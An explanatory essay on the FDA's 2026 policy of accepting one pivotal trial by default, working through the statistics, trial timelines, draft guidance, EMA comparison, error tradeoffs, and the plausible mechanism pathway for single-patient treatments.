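In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2026, Vinay Prasad, then the head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency would by default require one pivotal trial instead of two. They argue that two trials made sense when scientists understood much less about how drugs work, but that a company can now also show that its drug acts on the intended protein and changes blood measurements as expected. These findings, or results from animals, related diseases or similar drugs, can serve as the "confirmatory evidence" that the law requires alongside a single trial.

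In 2001, for example, the FDA approved imatinib on the basis of blood counts. The drug worked so well that national statistics showed a visible fall in deaths from the leukaemia it treats. But imatinib is an easy case, because most drugs work much less well.

A second trial mainly protects against luck. With the usual two-sided 5% test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help patients. The chance that it passes two independent trials is

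0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

A single trial can match that protection if its result has to be at least 3.23 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* quotes Makary as saying that one trial can have the same statistical power as two. That is true, but such a trial has to be bigger than an ordinary one.

The next table applies this to the imaginary drug that prevents a fifth of events. Sites enrol 500 patients a month until the trial ends, and 10% of patients on placebo have an event each year. Each ordinary trial has 90% power, so the drug has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of passing two. The strict trial also has 81% power, to make the comparison fair.

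| Design | Events needed | Patients enrolled | Months | Chance that a useless drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary trial | 845 | 10,600 | 21 | 1 in 40 |
| One strict trial | about 1,350 | 13,600 | 27 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Two trials at once, sharing 500 patients a month | 1,690 | 15,200 | 30 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Two trials at once, with 500 patients a month each | 1,690 | 21,200 | 21 | 1 in 1,600 |
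| Two trials in sequence | 1,690 | 21,200 | 42, plus the gap | 1 in 1,600 |

Dropping the second trial saves 21 months or more if the company would have run the two trials one after the other. It saves nine months if the trials would have run at the same time and competed for patients, and nothing if the company could have opened twice as many sites. Companies often run their two pivotal trials at the same time, so the smaller savings are more typical. If the FDA requires the same protection against chance results, one trial held to a stricter standard is only three months faster than two that compete for patients.

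Requiring only one trial won't save time for many drugs, because they never needed a second. AgencyIQ's *The majority of novel drugs approved by FDA rely on evidence* reports that 33 of the 50 new drugs approved in 2024 relied on one pivotal trial, as did 35 of 55 in 2023. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Many Drugs Approved by FDA Based on Results of a Single Study* reports that, in Kaplan's study, the average number of studies behind each approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. In cancer, one trial has been normal for decades. Kristen Hege, who has developed cancer drugs since the 1990s, told BioSpace in *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* that she had never run two trials for an approval.

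If the policy saved nine months for the remaining third of drugs, the average saving across all new drugs would be three months, or about 2.5% of a ten-year path.

The money saved may matter more. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and a small company might need a year or more to raise that. But a company that runs only one trial may treat too few patients to meet the safety standard of about 1,500.

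### What the FDA's draft asks for

The policy became more demanding when the FDA turned it into draft guidance in June 2026. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out two main ways to get approval with one trial.

A company with strong confirmatory evidence can run an ordinary pivotal trial. That evidence would usually come from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs that work the same way. A sixth drug of a familiar type could therefore qualify more easily than the first drug of a new type.

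A company without such evidence needs a "highly persuasive" trial. The trial should measure something that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible harm, and the benefit should appear across different groups of patients and on several outcomes. If there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work, the usual 2.5% threshold may not be strict enough. A drug with a new mechanism might therefore need a trial similar to the strict one in the table.

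The draft also allows a looser threshold in some circumstances. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a memo from the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that companies ask for examples of when each threshold would apply. Companies need these examples because they have to set the size of a trial years before the FDA judges how persuasive its results are.

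Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, objected to how the agency made the decision. He told RAPS that the February article didn't mention consulting anyone inside or outside the agency, and questioned whether the FDA had considered the effect on regulators abroad. A company that needs a second trial to sell its drug in another country won't save much by skipping it in the United States.

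Europe may not be much of an obstacle, because the European Medicines Agency already accepts one pivotal trial for some uses, according to iMedic's *FDA Shifts to Single Pivotal Trial Standard*. The agency has long advised that such a trial should produce much stronger statistical evidence than the usual 5% test requires, a standard similar to the FDA's "highly persuasive" trial. European reviews aren't much quicker. The agency has 210 days for a standard assessment, but the clock stops while companies answer questions, and the European Commission must then issue the licence. Even abolishing those 210 days would save far less time than the 597 days that patients in the average EU country then wait for public funding.

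### Bad drugs approved and good drugs delayed

A regulator can make two mistakes: approving a drug that doesn't work, or delaying or rejecting one that does. Requiring a second trial makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends heavily on what share of the drugs in pivotal trials work.

Suppose 1,000 drugs enter pivotal trials, each trial has 90% power, and the FDA approves any drug that passes the trials it requires.

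| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Good drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 450 | 50 | about 12 |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 95 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | One | 90 | 10 | about 22 |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 19 | fewer than 1 |

When half the drugs work, requiring a second trial keeps out 12 useless drugs but also rejects 45 good ones. When only a tenth work, it keeps out 22 useless drugs and rejects nine good ones. Norstella's figure of 55% for Phase III success suggests that the average field is closer to the first case, but fields such as Alzheimer's disease have a far worse record. Larger trials would reject fewer good drugs but would take more time and money.

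We can roughly estimate the harm too. Suppose 10,000 people a year would take a drug. If it works, it prevents 100 deaths a year, so waiting nine months for a second trial means 75 people die whom the drug would have saved. If it is useless and its side effects kill 20 people a year, it would kill 240 people if it stayed on the market for 12 years, as Makena did.

If half of the drugs tested work, a drug that has passed one trial has a 2.7% chance of being useless. Waiting would then lead to about 73 deaths on average, and approving the drug immediately would lead to about six. If a tenth of the drugs work, the chance that the drug is useless rises to 20%, and waiting would lead to about 60 deaths, compared with 48 for immediate approval. In this second case, waiting would be the better choice if the side effects were 50% worse.

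These numbers are invented, and they leave out the money spent on useless drugs and the patients who take one instead of something better. But they show why a single rule for all drugs is hard to defend. They also suggest that AI could raise or lower the amount of evidence the FDA should require. If AI helps companies pick drugs that work, one trial will be enough more often. If it mainly makes weak candidates cheap to produce, and companies take more of them into large trials, the FDA will need to be stricter.

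A trial can also mislead for reasons other than luck. Prasad and Makary point out that two trials are no better than one if both compare the new drug with an outdated treatment. But unlike a stricter statistical threshold, a second trial run by different people in different hospitals can reveal mistakes specific to the first.

Patricia Zettler, a law professor and former FDA lawyer, told STAT (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*) that critics considered the approval standard too low even before the change. Other legal experts doubted that the agency could drop the two-trial standard. The law lets the FDA accept one trial when it decides the science justifies it, which may require a separate decision for each drug.

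Regulators may lean towards caution because the harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. People harmed by a bad drug can testify before Congress, but nobody can name the people who would have lived if a good drug had arrived nine months earlier. Companies and patients' groups push hard for approval, though, so it isn't obvious which pressure is stronger.

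### Asking what each trial is for

In their Petrie-Flom Center article, Epstein and Niazi propose a test that could help the FDA decide what evidence to require. For each major requirement, the FDA should state the uncertainty it is meant to resolve. It should accept laboratory data, a validated model or a small study if any of these can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can.

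Their best example is biosimilars. Laboratories can now compare a copy with the original in such detail that a trial of its benefits may add very little. (Niazi has long argued for dropping these trials.)

The test gives different results for different osteoporosis drugs. For a copy of denosumab, the main uncertainty is whether it matches the original, and laboratory tests can largely settle that. For a drug that acts on a new protein, nobody knows whether denser bones will mean fewer fractures, or whether the drug causes strokes, as odanacatib did. Laboratory tests can't reliably settle those questions, so the company would still need a large trial.

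The test is harder to apply when experts disagree about what is uncertain. A company will say that its AI model has settled a question, and a reviewer may have no independent way to check. Epstein and Niazi therefore want the FDA to judge models against what happened to real patients, and to see the models' training data, assumptions and known failures. They also want monitoring to continue after approval.

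OpenAI's paper doesn't ask the FDA to accept weaker evidence, although the company has an obvious interest in faster approval of drugs designed with AI. The paper calls trials "the real bottleneck" and recommends better access to medical data, AI systems for public researchers, more capacity to run trials, and training. It also cites a McKinsey estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. On a ten-year path, that would save over two years, which is more than an instant review could save.

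### Treatments designed for one patient

Some genetic diseases are too rare for even one ordinary trial. In early 2025, according to OpenAI, researchers designed a gene-editing treatment for a single baby in six months. With only one patient, they could not have run a randomised trial.

For such cases Prasad and Makary proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway in November 2025. As Arnold & Porter summarise it, the case for a treatment would rest on these points:

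- Scientists understand how the disease works.
- The treatment acts on the underlying abnormality.
- Tests confirm that it reached or edited its target.
- Doctors know what usually happens to untreated patients.
- The patient's symptoms or the course of the disease improve.

The fourth point takes the place of a placebo group. Suppose only 5% of untreated patients ever improve. If three patients receive the treatment and all improve, the chance that all three would have improved without it is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. That rules out luck more strongly than two ordinary trials do, but only if the 5% figure is right and the three patients started out no healthier than usual.

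Treating three patients provides almost no evidence about safety. A side effect that occurs in 63% of patients would still have a 5% chance of affecting none of the three. A family whose child would otherwise die may reasonably accept that uncertainty. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the FDA to ask for more data after approval in return for accepting less beforehand.

The FDA published draft guidance on the pathway in February 2026. It covers individualised treatments, such as gene editing and RNA-based drugs, for genetic conditions with a known cause. The pathway could save these patients a great deal of time, since they usually have no approved treatment. But it would be hard to apply to common diseases. Many people with osteoporosis would not break a bone in any given year even without treatment, so three treated patients avoiding fractures would not show that a drug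 worked.

### Which of these policies will last?

The two people who wrote the single-trial policy have left the FDA. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Diamantas, a lawyer who had run the agency's food division, took over temporarily. The White House withdrew its nominee for permanent commissioner, Heidi Overton, in November. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December. Sara Brenner, who once worked in the FDA's medical devices division, will lead the agency for now, and some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

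Before leaving, Diamantas told Representative Diana DeGette that several of Makary's announcements had never been official policy. These included the article on the plausible mechanism pathway and the web page that set out the voucher programme, but not the February article on single trials.

| Policy | Standing |
|---|---|
| One pivotal trial as the default | Draft guidance from June 2026; comments closed on 22 September |
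| Plausible mechanism pathway | Draft guidance from February 2026; the earlier article is not policy |
| National priority vouchers | Still running in July 2026, when the FDA was considering whether to issue formal guidance |
| Following trials in real time | Pilot with two companies |

The main ideas have survived Makary's departure, but none is secure, because the FDA can revise or abandon a draft and even final guidance doesn't bind it. DeGette complained that companies plan trials over many years and can't change those plans each time a commissioner gives an interview.

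A company that starts a three-year pivotal trial in 2027 will probably apply for approval in 2030, under a different president and perhaps a commissioner who prefers two trials. It can discuss its plan with the FDA beforehand, as the June draft advises, but that would not guarantee approval. Some companies will probably run a second trial anyway as insurance, so the new default will save them no time.
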